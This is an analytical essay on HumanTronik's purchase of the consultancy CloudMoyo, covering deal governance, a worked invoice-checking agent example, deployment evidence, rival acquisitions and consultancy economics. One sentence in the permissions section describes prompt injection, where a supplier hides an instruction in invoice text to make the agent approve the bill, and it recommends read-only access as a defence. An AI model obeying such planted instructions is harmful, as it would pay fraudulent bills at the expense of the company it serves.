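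Delaware, where many American companies are registered, has a similar law. A court there won't overturn a deal just because a director had a stake in it, if informed directors or shareholders with no stake in it approved it in good faith, or if the terms were fair to the company. It isn't clear that Delaware law applies to HumanTronik.

A startup with only a few owners may have no independent director to ask, and a full valuation can cost more than a small deal justifies. The simplest protection is then for every owner on both sides to see the facts and agree to the price in writing. The companies may have done this, or something more formal. Private companies seldom publish such arrangements, so the lack of a public account is not a warning sign.

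There is no evidence of wrongdoing by Darda or anybody else in the deal. Former colleagues often buy each other's companies, partly because they know what they are getting. Darda had known CloudMoyo since before it was a company, and was less likely than a stranger to discover after the purchase that its customers were unhappy or its best engineers were about to leave.

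## How an AI platform and a consultancy are meant to work together

In the September announcement, the companies justified the deal as a division of labour (CloudMoyo, 2026). HumanTronik brings an AI platform and people who understand frontier models, and CloudMoyo brings delivery staff and customers.

CloudMoyo could help HumanTronik sell to large companies, which is hard for a startup in its first year. The buyer's security team wants to inspect the software, and someone has to justify showing the company's invoices to a supplier without a track record. CloudMoyo has already passed these checks at its own customers, so HumanTronik could offer them its platform as an addition to work already under way.

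CloudMoyo, in return, would get software components it can reuse. Consultants who build an application for one customer often have to build much of it again for the next. As a hypothetical example, if a first project takes 3,000 hours and the platform lets the team reuse a third of the work, a similar project would take 2,000 hours, and CloudMoyo could cut its price or keep the difference. The companies have not published a figure for how much work the platform saves, and the saving would be small if every customer's systems turned out to be different.

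### An invoice-checking agent, step by step

No public account exists of a project the two firms have done together, so the example here is hypothetical, including its figures. The food manufacturer that buys cardboard boxes receives 60,000 supplier invoices a year and wants an AI agent to check them against its contracts before the company pays them.

The manufacturer's ERP system probably does some checking already. Many such systems compare each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and hold the payment if they differ. But suppose the contract price is $0.50 a box and somebody typed $0.52 into the purchase order. The order, the delivery record and the invoice all match, and the manufacturer overpays by $2,000 on every 100,000 boxes. The agent has to read the contract to catch the error.

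Data access comes first and is mostly a job for delivery staff, who find the signed contracts and work out which amendments go with them. The platform can then read the documents and put the prices, discounts and payment terms in a table. A common problem is a missing document. Even with a better model, the agent will flag a correct invoice if the signed amendment raising the price to $0.52 is still in a purchasing manager's email.

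The manufacturer's IT department then decides on **permissions**, meaning which records the agent may read and what it may change. Delivery staff turn the decision into rules, and the platform enforces them. Giving the agent an administrator's account would let the trial start quickly, but anyone who can put questions to the agent might then learn what the company pays its lawyers. Suppliers are also a risk because they write the invoices. A dishonest supplier could hide an instruction to approve the bill in the invoice text, a trick known as prompt injection. At the start, the safest protection is to let the agent read invoices but not pay them.

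**Connecting the agent to existing systems** is split more evenly between the platform and the consultancy. A platform may come with ready-made connectors for the common ERP systems, but delivery staff still have to work out what each field means at this particular company. Units cause a lot of trouble. For example, the supplier may bill by the pallet when the contract sets a price per box, so somebody has to record that a pallet holds 2,000 boxes. It also helps to leave the arithmetic to ordinary code, so that the model finds the price in the contract and a conventional program multiplies it by the quantity and compares the total with the invoice. The 2% rebate also requires a connection to the year's order totals.

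Delivery staff next **test the agent on past invoices**. They take 2,000 old invoices, which the accounts department checks by hand, finding 100 that break the contract terms. The agent then checks the same 2,000 and flags 130. Of those, 80 are real errors and 50 are false alarms, so the agent misses 20 of the 100 errors.

The agent judged 1,930 of the 2,000 invoices correctly, an accuracy of 96.5%, but an agent that never flagged anything would score 95%. Recall and precision are more useful measures. The agent found 80% of the errors (its recall), and about 62% of its flags were right (its precision). The software can calculate these figures in seconds, but people have to supply the correct answers, and those answers are often the weak point because accounts staff may have missed errors themselves. The engineers may also adjust the agent until it does well on these 2,000 invoices and then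 find that it does worse on new ones, so they need to keep some invoices back for a final test.

At the same rates, a full year would bring 3,900 flags, 1,500 of them false. For each flag, the platform shows a clerk the invoice, the contract clause and the difference between them, and the clerk decides whether to approve payment. At ten minutes a flag, this would take 650 hours a year. Clerks who see frequent false alarms may start clearing flags without reading them. Delivery staff can train the clerks and reduce their load by setting the platform to ignore differences under, say, $20, but the manufacturer's employees still decide whether to pay.

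In a cautious **launch**, the agent checks live invoices for a month while nobody acts on the results. The manufacturer then switches it on for one group of suppliers and later for the rest. Delivery staff manage this process. When it fails, the cause is usually that the accounts department keeps using its old spreadsheet or the purchasing manager doesn't want to argue with a supplier over $150, rather than a problem with the AI.

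The last job, **monitoring**, continues for as long as the agent is in use. The platform logs what the agent read and decided, but people still have to check a sample of the invoices it passed, because the errors it missed would otherwise go unnoticed. The team also has to repeat the tests whenever contracts renew at new prices or model developers replace old versions. CloudMoyo could sell this work as managed services. Companies often fail to budget for it because the project looks finished on launch day.

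Suppose the average error is $150. The agent then saves $360,000 a year and misses another $90,000 in errors. If the project costs $400,000 to build and $100,000 a year to run, and the clerks' time costs $50 an hour, the manufacturer has a net loss of $172,500 after the first year. A net saving of $227,500 in the second year more than recovers that loss. The result depends heavily on the building cost, which is mostly delivery work. For the next customer, it therefore depends on how much of that work the platform can eliminate.

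The invoice example favours the companies' argument because people do most of the work before and after the model reads an invoice. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar sequence for its own services business. Its engineers first find out where AI would be most valuable, then choose a few workflows with the customer's managers, and then connect the models to the customer's data, tools and controls.

But a customer might not need a custom project. In November Docusign, best known for electronic signatures, said it was buying Suplari, whose AI analyses company spending and supplier data. Docusign plans to use Suplari's AI with its own to find savings and flag purchases that fall outside contract terms (Bishop, 2026, *A rare second exit*). The box manufacturer has a similar problem. Rivvun, the startup founded by former Icertis executives, is after the same money. If products like these work well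 with ordinary contracts, HumanTronik and CloudMoyo will have to look for customers whose contracts or systems are unusual.

### Does deployment hold companies back more than the models do?

The case for pairing an AI platform with a consultancy assumes that companies can already get capable models but struggle to put them to use. People in the industry often say this. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) argues that frontier models are becoming more alike, which makes it harder for developers to win customers on performance alone. In a Goldman Sachs press release, Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, called the shortage of skilled implementation partners "one of the most significant bottlenecks to enterprise AI adoption". Blackstone was investing in a company that would supply such partners, so Gray had reason both to believe this and to say it publicly.

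Staff at BBVA, a Spanish bank, had spent months on an AI tool for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer showed them a different way to build it, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The new design included a set of agents to check the work of the other agents, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%. If the underlying model stayed the same, the improvement came from knowing how to use it, which is the kind of expertise HumanTronik says it has. However, BBVA has also invested in OpenAI's services company, and a credit tool with 80% accuracy still needs a person to check its work.

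The most cited study is *The GenAI Divide*, which Challapally and colleagues published in July 2025 for NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops ways for AI agents to work together. They interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. Their headline finding was that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI.

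The 95% figure is much weaker than it sounds because it includes organisations that never ran a pilot. It covers AI tools built for a specific task, which 60% of organisations had looked at, 20% had piloted and 5% had successfully put into use. One in four of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, which is unimpressive but fairly ordinary for new business software. General chatbots did far better, with about 40% of organisations putting them into use.

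The definition of success is also loose. A tool counted if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit, and the authors warned that the definition might vary between organisations. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it is two or three companies. The authors looked for returns about six months after a pilot, when the hypothetical invoice agent would still be losing money. NANDA also has an interest in the conclusion, because the report recommends agents that remember and learn, and NANDA builds infrastructure for agents.

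The report's comparison of bought and in-house systems matters more for HumanTronik. Projects with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time, against 33% for systems that companies built themselves. HumanTronik and CloudMoyo could cite this to customers, but the figures are self-reported and measure deployment rather than financial return. The projects may also have differed from the start, since companies are likely to buy tools for common tasks and build their own for unusual ones, which are harder whoever does the work. I expect experienced outsiders to have some advantage, but the report doesn't establish that it is twofold.

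A company with enough engineers can do a lot of AI work in-house. The American bank BNY built its own AI platform, Eliza, on models from OpenAI and others. OpenAI reports more than 125 uses in operation and 20,000 employees building agents. These figures show that people at BNY use the platform, but it's hard to tell from them how much money the bank has made or saved. OpenAI is also a supplier to BNY, so its account is unlikely to cover the uses that failed.

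McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025* has a much larger sample of 1,993 people in 105 countries, surveyed in mid-2025. Some 88% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but nearly two thirds said it hadn't begun to extend AI across the whole organisation. Only 39% credited AI with any effect on operating profit. The organisations that gained most were nearly three times as likely as the others to have fundamentally redesigned how people worked. That fits the deployment argument, but well-run companies may simply be better at both redesigning work and gaining from AI. McKinsey also sells such redesigns and, like BBVA, has invested in OpenAI's services company.

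A Danish study has no such interest behind it. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, and the economists found no significant effect on earnings or hours. When employers encouraged chatbot use, 83% of workers had used them, compared with 47% elsewhere. Both groups had access to the same products, so employer encouragement seems to strongly affect whether people use AI at all. However, the surveys date from 2023 and 2024 and cover chatbots, which are much simpler to introduce than an agent connected to an ERP system.

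The evidence shows that many companies get little from the AI they have, and that help with deployment sometimes makes a large difference. It's harder to tell whether deployment matters more than the AI's ability, because the two overlap. *The GenAI Divide* blames tools that don't remember context or learn from corrections, which is at least partly a limit of the software. Models have also improved enormously since these surveys. A model that can read a badly scanned contract and notice that an amendment seems to be missing saves delivery staff some work, but it can't decide whether the purchasing records or the finance records are right. For invoice checking in late 2026, the customer's data and habits are probably a larger obstacle than the model's ability.

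### Buying, hiring or partnering

Even if HumanTronik needs delivery staff, it could have hired engineers or signed a partnership with CloudMoyo instead of buying the company.

Hiring would have let HumanTronik choose people for their AI skills. It would want engineers who work inside the customer's organisation and write software around the way it operates. They are often called forward deployed engineers, a job that the software company Palantir made popular. Demand for them and for similar roles grew 42-fold between 2023 and 2025, according to LinkedIn figures in iTiger's *Artificial Intelligencer-The secret weapon in enterprise AI*. Employers created only about 9,000 such roles worldwide, so the growth started from almost nothing, but it suggests that a new startup would compete with richer employers for a small group of people. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes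 to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that even the ventures AI developers have set up with private equity firms are still working out how to hire enough engineers.

Hiring is also slow, since a team of 100 takes 20 months to assemble at five recruits a month. Unlike new recruits, CloudMoyo's staff came with customers and experience of working together.

A partnership is the cheapest of the options and the easiest to end. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies on partners to serve its largest customers. Its *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) names Accenture, Deloitte and PwC among these partners and says that systems integrators lead this work at the world's largest companies. CloudMoyo is a much smaller firm of the same type, and Darda had known Kedia for over a decade, so the two could surely have agreed on a similar partnership.

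A partner can leave, or another company can buy it. Fractional AI, a San Francisco consultancy, had been an OpenAI partner for 11 months when a venture backed by Anthropic bought it. The partnership then ended, according to MarketScale. HumanTronik now owns CloudMoyo, so it can't lose it in that way. It can also decide which projects CloudMoyo's staff work on, whereas an independent consultancy would put its best people on the work that earned it the most.

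In exchange, HumanTronik has taken on the whole firm and its payroll, including the staff who install Icertis's software and maintain crew systems for railways, whether or not that work can use an AI platform. A partnership on two or three projects would have shown how well the platform suited CloudMoyo's customers before the purchase. The founders may have run such a trial privately. If they didn't, buying so early makes sense mainly if they expect to need most of the staff soon or feared that someone else would buy the company first.

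### What OpenAI and Anthropic have bought

That fear would have been reasonable in 2026. On 11 May, OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company to place engineers inside customers' organisations and buy firms that can help. OpenAI controls and majority-owns the company, which has more than $4 billion from investors. The private equity firm TPG leads the investors, who include B Capital, where Kabir Narang was a partner until last year.

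OpenAI bought Tomoro, a consultancy with offices in Edinburgh and London, to give the new Deployment Company about 150 engineers and deployment specialists from the start. The Next Web's *OpenAI just acquired the consulting firm it was born alongside* reports that Tomoro began in 2023 in alliance with OpenAI, had Tesco and Virgin Atlantic as clients, and increased its monthly revenue tenfold in a year. The article values the Deployment Company at $14 billion. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a price for Tomoro. The purchase needed regulatory approval and has apparently gone through, since the law firm Slaughter and May, which advised OpenAI, describes it in the past tense.

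In July the Deployment Company agreed to buy Northslope, an applied AI firm whose founders came from Palantir, again without disclosing the terms. Axios reported that the deal would bring the number of forward deployed engineers into the hundreds. According to 赵, the company was still choosing its first customers that month and planned to favour organisations that had worked with OpenAI for a long time. The BBVA result came from OpenAI's earlier in-house team, and there are no published results yet for the Deployment Company's own projects.

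Anthropic took a slightly different approach, announcing on 4 May a separate services company with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and the private equity firm Hellman & Friedman to serve mid-sized businesses that lack the engineers to do the work themselves. The investors committed $1.5 billion. Later that month the venture bought Fractional AI to serve as its core. The companies did not disclose the price, according to SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026). In July Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced that the venture would be called Ode with Anthropic and confirmed that Fractional's two founders would run it.

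In August, Ode bought another consultancy, Casper Studios, also for an undisclosed price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios*). *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* (Millward, 2026) explains that Ode wanted the firm's experience in connecting Claude to the systems that customers' employees already use. By then, Ode had a senior engineering team of roughly 160, according to a Wall Street Journal figure repeated in *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

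The most specific result so far comes from Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026). Le Fil IA is a French site whose articles are written by AI agents, so the details deserve some caution. The article reports that Ode built an agent for LogicGate, which sells risk-management software, for a fixed fee of a few million dollars. LogicGate now sets up a new customer in 90 days or fewer, down from 120. It owns the agent outright and has started selling it to other businesses.

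Most of Ode's several dozen clients have similar terms. They pay a fixed fee and keep the software, which they can resell without paying Ode a royalty. These terms would be awkward for HumanTronik, because its savings depend on using the same work for several customers. It would probably have to keep the platform and give each customer only the parts made for them. Fewer than 10% of Ode's clients pay bonuses tied to results, though Ode wants to raise that share. Invoice checking would suit such bonuses better than most projects, since both sides can count the money saved. But a 15% share of the hypothetical $360,000 is $54,000 a year, far too little to pay for a $400,000 project without a fixed fee.

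These purchases show that well-funded companies share HumanTronik's view of where the work is. They are weaker evidence on whether CloudMoyo was the right firm to buy, because Tomoro, Fractional and Casper were young consultancies that specialised in AI. CloudMoyo is older, and more of its staff specialise in Icertis and data systems than in AI. Those staff are useful for finding a missing amendment or sorting out pallets and boxes, but the harder parts of designing and testing an agent may fall to HumanTronik's own staff.

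## What could make the combination fail

A consultancy earns most of its money by selling its staff's time, and HumanTronik has bought one just as AI is becoming able to do some of that staff's work. HumanTronik presumably wants to use its own platform to cut the hours a project takes. Whether that raises or lowers CloudMoyo's profits depends largely on how it charges its customers, and CloudMoyo doesn't publish its prices.

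### Fewer hours to bill

A hypothetical consultancy has 100 consultants who each work 2,000 hours a year. Customers pay for 66.4% of those hours, a share called utilisation. The other hours go on training, sales pitches and waiting for the next project. The firm bills 132,800 hours a year at $100 an hour and takes in $13.28 million.

AI then cuts the hours on each project by 30%. If the firm charges by the hour and has the same projects as before, it bills 92,960 hours and takes in $9.30 million. If it charges a fixed price for each project, it still takes in $13.28 million, and its consultants have 39,840 hours free for other work.

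The firm that charges by the hour loses 30% of its revenue while its salaries stay the same, so its profit falls by much more than 30%. Deltek's *Professional Services Benchmarks* (2026) puts the average profit of consultancies and similar firms in 2025 at 9.9% of revenue, before interest, tax and depreciation. At that rate, the hypothetical firm used to make about $1.3 million a year. It now loses about $2.7 million a year, and to recover it has to win 43% more projects or cut jobs.

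If rivals can use the same AI, fixed prices raise profits only temporarily. A project that used to take 1,000 hours sold for $100,000 and cost the firm about $90,000. It now takes 700 hours and costs about $63,000, which leaves a profit of $37,000 at the same price. A rival with the same costs can afford to bid $90,000 for the next project, and another can bid $80,000. They have a reason to keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $70,000, where profit is back to about 10% of the price. At that point, the same number of projects brings in $9.30 million, as it would under hourly billing.

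The price would probably fall more slowly in practice, because existing contracts have to run out first and customers find it hard to compare bids when every company's systems are different. But a consultancy can keep the extra profit for years only if it saves hours that its rivals can't. If HumanTronik's platform cut the hours on a project by 30% while ordinary AI tools cut them by 15%, CloudMoyo could match a market price of $85,000 and still make about $22,000. That advantage and the fees HumanTronik could charge for the software are the companies' best answer to this risk, but the advantage depends on how many hours the platform saves, which they haven't published.

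### What has happened to consultancies so far

Software vendors have been repeating the utilisation figure in the example for much of the year. In July, Certinia, which sells software for running consultancies, cited 66.4% as a historic low when it bought an AI startup (Bacudo (2026), in *Certinia buys Moonnox to boost AI services delivery*). A month earlier, Certinia had written on its blog about the falling utilisation reported in a study by SPI Research, which surveys the industry (Johansen (2026), in *Analyzing the 2026 SPI Research Professional Services Maturity Benchmark Report*).

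SPI Research (2026) surveyed 509 firms in 2025 and found the lowest utilisation in the survey's 19 years. Deltek sponsors the survey and, like Certinia, sells software meant to raise utilisation, so both have a reason to publicise low utilisation.

Deltek reports that utilisation fell from 73.2% in 2021 to 68.9% in 2024 and 66.4% in 2025. Most of the decline came by 2024, when only 19.3% of projects used generative AI, so the timing doesn't fit AI as the cause very well. Deltek attributes slow revenue growth to cautious clients and delayed decisions, which would also leave consultants waiting for work.

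Low utilisation still matters for CloudMoyo because small changes in it have a large effect on profit. At the 2021 level, the hypothetical firm would bill another $1.36 million a year without hiring anyone, which is slightly more than its entire profit. AI that frees consultants' time lowers utilisation further unless the sales staff find them other work.

Revenue per consultant rose from $199,000 in 2024 to $210,000 in 2025, although customers paid for a smaller share of each consultant's time. If a consultant works 2,000 hours a year, revenue per billed hour rose nearly 10%, from about $144 to $158. Firms may have raised their rates, or they may have moved away from hourly billing. Rocketlane's *2026 Professional Services Maturity™ Benchmark Report* (2026), a version of the same study, credits "value-based pricing and tighter execution" for the highest project margins in five years. Value-based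 pricing means charging for what the result is worth to the customer.

These better project margins have barely raised the firms' overall profits, which went from 9.8% of revenue in 2024 to 9.9% in 2025, still below the five-year average of 13.8%. One likely reason is that project margins leave out the cost of consultants who aren't on a project.

Consultancies in the survey were still growing in 2025, by 5.2% on average, and 40% of them were selling AI services. That is mildly reassuring for HumanTronik. But the survey combines IT consultancies with architects, engineers and software companies, and its 2025 data predate the much stronger AI models of late 2026, so it can't show how those models are affecting the revenue of IT services firms.

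Spaulding Ridge, a consultancy that installs cloud software, told Certinia this year that an AI agent had cut the time to draft a technical design document from about 80 hours to under 20. The figure covers a single task, and the founder gave it while endorsing a supplier's purchase. On a 1,000-hour project, saving 60 hours is a 6% cut. To reach 30%, AI would have to save the same share of time on tasks that make up 40% of the project.

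### What the Remote Labor Index measures

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how often AI can do a whole paid project without help. It uses 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients. Each has a written brief, the files a person would need and a professional's finished work. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and three people then compare its work with the professional's. The majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

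In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects and would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many of the failures were crude, such as corrupt files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

By July 2026 the best result was 16%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 41.3%. The table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 17.9% for the previous version, less than half the new score, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

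Some of the progress since 2025 comes from giving agents more time, software and feedback, rather than from better models. The researchers' own set-up for the first tests normally stopped an agent after an hour. In the July tests, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each piece of work so that the first could revise it. The improvement is still real, because a business can give its agents the same advantages.

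The index also shows why competition on price could be fierce. In the 2025 tests, an AI attempt cost $2.34 on average, while the median project had cost the client $200. Agents that run for a day cost more than $2.34, but a freelancer whose work an agent can fully replace still has little room to cut prices.

The 41% figure can't be applied directly to CloudMoyo's work, though, because the projects lean heavily towards video, 3D modelling, graphic design and architecture. They include some data extraction, data analysis and management consulting, but nothing from the category that covers databases, security and ERP software, where much of CloudMoyo's work would fall. The researchers also excluded projects that require talking to the client, working in a team or testing the client's live systems. The median project took 11.5 hours, about a day and a half of a consultant's time.

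The biggest difference is that Mazeika and colleagues made sure every brief and set of files contained all the information the work required. The food manufacturer's contract amendment is in a purchasing manager's email, and nobody has told the consultant that it exists. Much of what a customer pays a systems integrator to do is gather the information that the index provides at the start.

The index could also understate the threat from AI. The researchers left out most writing work, partly because AI could already do much of it, and consultants write many documents. An agent can also save hours on a project it can't finish, so a consultancy could lose 30% of its billable hours even if AI completed none of its projects alone.

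Tasks from inside an organisation are a closer match. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models work that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background themselves. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%. In an earlier attempt at Epoch, AI failed every task that one researcher tried to hand over.

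Newer models still fall short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including those two, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Planning a research project is very different from installing contract software, but both involve the difficulty of working out what a colleague wants.

AI will probably save CloudMoyo the most time on moving old contracts into a new system, writing code that connects two systems, and preparing tests and manuals. A 30% cut in hours looks quite plausible for projects that consist mostly of such work. But getting the legal and purchasing departments to agree on who approves a contract will take about as long as before. CloudMoyo's risk therefore depends on how its hours divide between these kinds of work and how fast the models improve.

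The platform also conflicts with hourly billing. In the earlier example, it cuts a 3,000-hour project to 2,000 hours, so a CloudMoyo manager who bills at $100 an hour loses $100,000 in revenue by using it. If HumanTronik judges that manager on hours billed, the manager will have a reason to say the platform doesn't suit the project. Changing how CloudMoyo charges clients and rewards managers may be as important as improving the software.

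### Microsoft and Icertis

Most of CloudMoyo's consultants work with products from Microsoft or Icertis. Both companies sell AI, as does HumanTronik, CloudMoyo's new owner. HumanTronik could therefore compete with CloudMoyo's partners, but only if its products do the same job as theirs for the same customers.

Very little is public about what HumanTronik's platform does, so the comparison has to be conditional:

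| Product | What customers use it for | When HumanTronik's platform would compete |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fabric | Collecting, storing and analysing company data | If it needs its own store of the data and can't work from Fabric |
| Microsoft Foundry | Building applications on AI models, including Claude | If developers use it to replace Foundry |
| Microsoft Copilot | Asking an AI assistant for help at work | If employees take the same questions to HumanTronik's software |
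| Icertis's Vera and Dioptra agents | Reviewing contracts and tracking what each side owes | If it comes with ready-made agents for contracts |

HumanTronik appears to overlap most with Microsoft, because Fabric and Foundry together fit the usual description of an enterprise AI platform. But software companies often build on Microsoft's products. If HumanTronik's platform runs on Azure and reads its data from Fabric, Microsoft earns money every time a customer uses it. Icertis has worked this way for years, and Microsoft became its customer.

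Microsoft also seems comfortable selling other companies' AI, since developers can buy Claude Fable 5.2 through Foundry even though Microsoft has its own assistant, Copilot. The first sentence of CloudMoyo's sale announcement paired HumanTronik's platform with CloudMoyo's Microsoft work, so the companies evidently want customers to see the two as complementary. Microsoft is also unlikely to see a startup in its first year as a threat. The risk would be higher if the platform ran on a rival cloud, because CloudMoyo would then have a reason to move customers off Azure.

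CloudMoyo's partnership with Icertis is more delicate than its partnership with Microsoft, because Icertis is much smaller and its whole business is contracts. HumanTronik's platform might do the same job as the contract agents CloudMoyo has been planning to build, partly with Vera. The food manufacturer would then have to choose between two ways of claiming its $24,000 rebate, and its adviser, CloudMoyo, would be owned by the company that sells one of them.

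Icertis could respond by sending new customers to other partners, such as Accenture or Deloitte. If 40 of the hypothetical firm's 100 consultants install Icertis's software and half of their work goes to rivals, the firm loses 20% of its revenue. That is about $2.7 million, or twice its annual profit. CloudMoyo doesn't publish how much of its revenue comes from Icertis projects, but it has so many Icertis-certified staff that the share is unlikely to be small.

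An acquisition can end a partnership. Fractional AI stopped being an OpenAI partner after an Anthropic-backed venture bought it. But OpenAI and Anthropic are direct competitors, and HumanTronik and Icertis can't yet be called that. There is no public sign that Icertis or Microsoft has objected to the deal. Darda knows Icertis's product better than almost anybody and can presumably see where a contract agent would cause trouble. But he no longer seems to have much say over how Icertis would react, and its new chief executive has no obligation to him.

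This dependence could become a conflict. The clearest warning sign would be HumanTronik selling its own contract product. CloudMoyo could reduce the harm by telling customers plainly that its owner sells AI software and by continuing to recommend Vera where it is the better choice, though some customers would still wonder whether its advice was impartial.

HumanTronik probably depends on a third set of suppliers, the developers of the models its platform uses. Two of these developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, now have services companies that compete with CloudMoyo for work. Both also set the terms of use for their models. By default, Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for its Fable models, which a customer's lawyers may not like when the data includes confidential contracts. Access to an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, was interrupted until Anthropic restored it. HumanTronik has good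 reason to build a platform that can switch between models, which would limit the damage from such problems.

### Staff and customers who leave

A consultancy that loses half its engineers has lost much of what the buyer paid for, whereas a software company would still own its software. The consultancy's staff know how each customer's systems work, and customers often trust a particular consultant more than the firm.

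Some departures are normal. Deltek reports that 11.3% of staff left the firms in its survey in 2025, a little below the five-year average of 12.8%. At that rate, the hypothetical consultancy would lose about 11 of its 100 consultants in an ordinary year. This is only a baseline for CloudMoyo, because Deltek gives no separate rate for firms that have just changed owners. After a sale, employees who were content under the old owners may start to wonder about their pay, manager or job, and recruiters know this is a good time to approach them.

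If the rate doubled for a year, the hypothetical firm would lose another 11 people. Each brings in about $132,800 a year, so if each post stayed empty for four months, the firm would forgo about $500,000 in revenue. It would save their salaries in the meantime, so the net cost would be much smaller, and the firm could survive it.

Which employees leave matters more than how many. HumanTronik most needs CloudMoyo's 50 or so AI experts, who are also the employees other companies most want to hire. Losing a dozen of them would barely change the company's overall figures but could leave it with too few people to put the platform into use. A consultant who has run the same customer's systems for six years would also be hard to replace, even if their job title is ordinary.

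The loss of a few customers could be worse. If the hypothetical firm has 20 customers of equal size, each pays it $664,000 a year. Losing two would wipe out its annual profit unless it quickly found other work for the consultants who served them. Some service contracts let a customer leave when the supplier changes hands, and a cautious customer may hold back new projects until it knows what the new owner wants.

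CloudMoyo has some protection against losing customers. A company that relies on it to run its contract software every day can't easily switch mid-year, and a railway would find it even harder to replace its crew system. The customers most likely to leave are those between projects, who can give the next one to another firm.

Kedia's decision to stay helps retain customers and senior staff, who can keep dealing with the chief executive they know and hear from him what will change. But he can't retain everyone himself, and most of the engineers in Pune are probably closest to their own managers.

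The founders' shared history should make an early clash less likely. CloudMoyo's values include FORTE, the set that Darda and Bodas wrote down at Icertis. Managers in many mergers disagree about how to treat employees, but these managers have at least used the same words for years. How much this matters to a young data engineer with a better offer is less clear. Higher pay, interesting AI work or HumanTronik shares earned by staying would probably matter more, and the companies haven't said whether they have offered any of these.

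If AI slowly reduces billable hours, departures could also let CloudMoyo shrink without redundancies. If it lost 11.3% of its staff every year and replaced nobody, it would be about 30% smaller after three years. But the people who leave are often those who can most easily find work elsewhere, so CloudMoyo might end up with the right number of consultants but too few who know how to use the platform.
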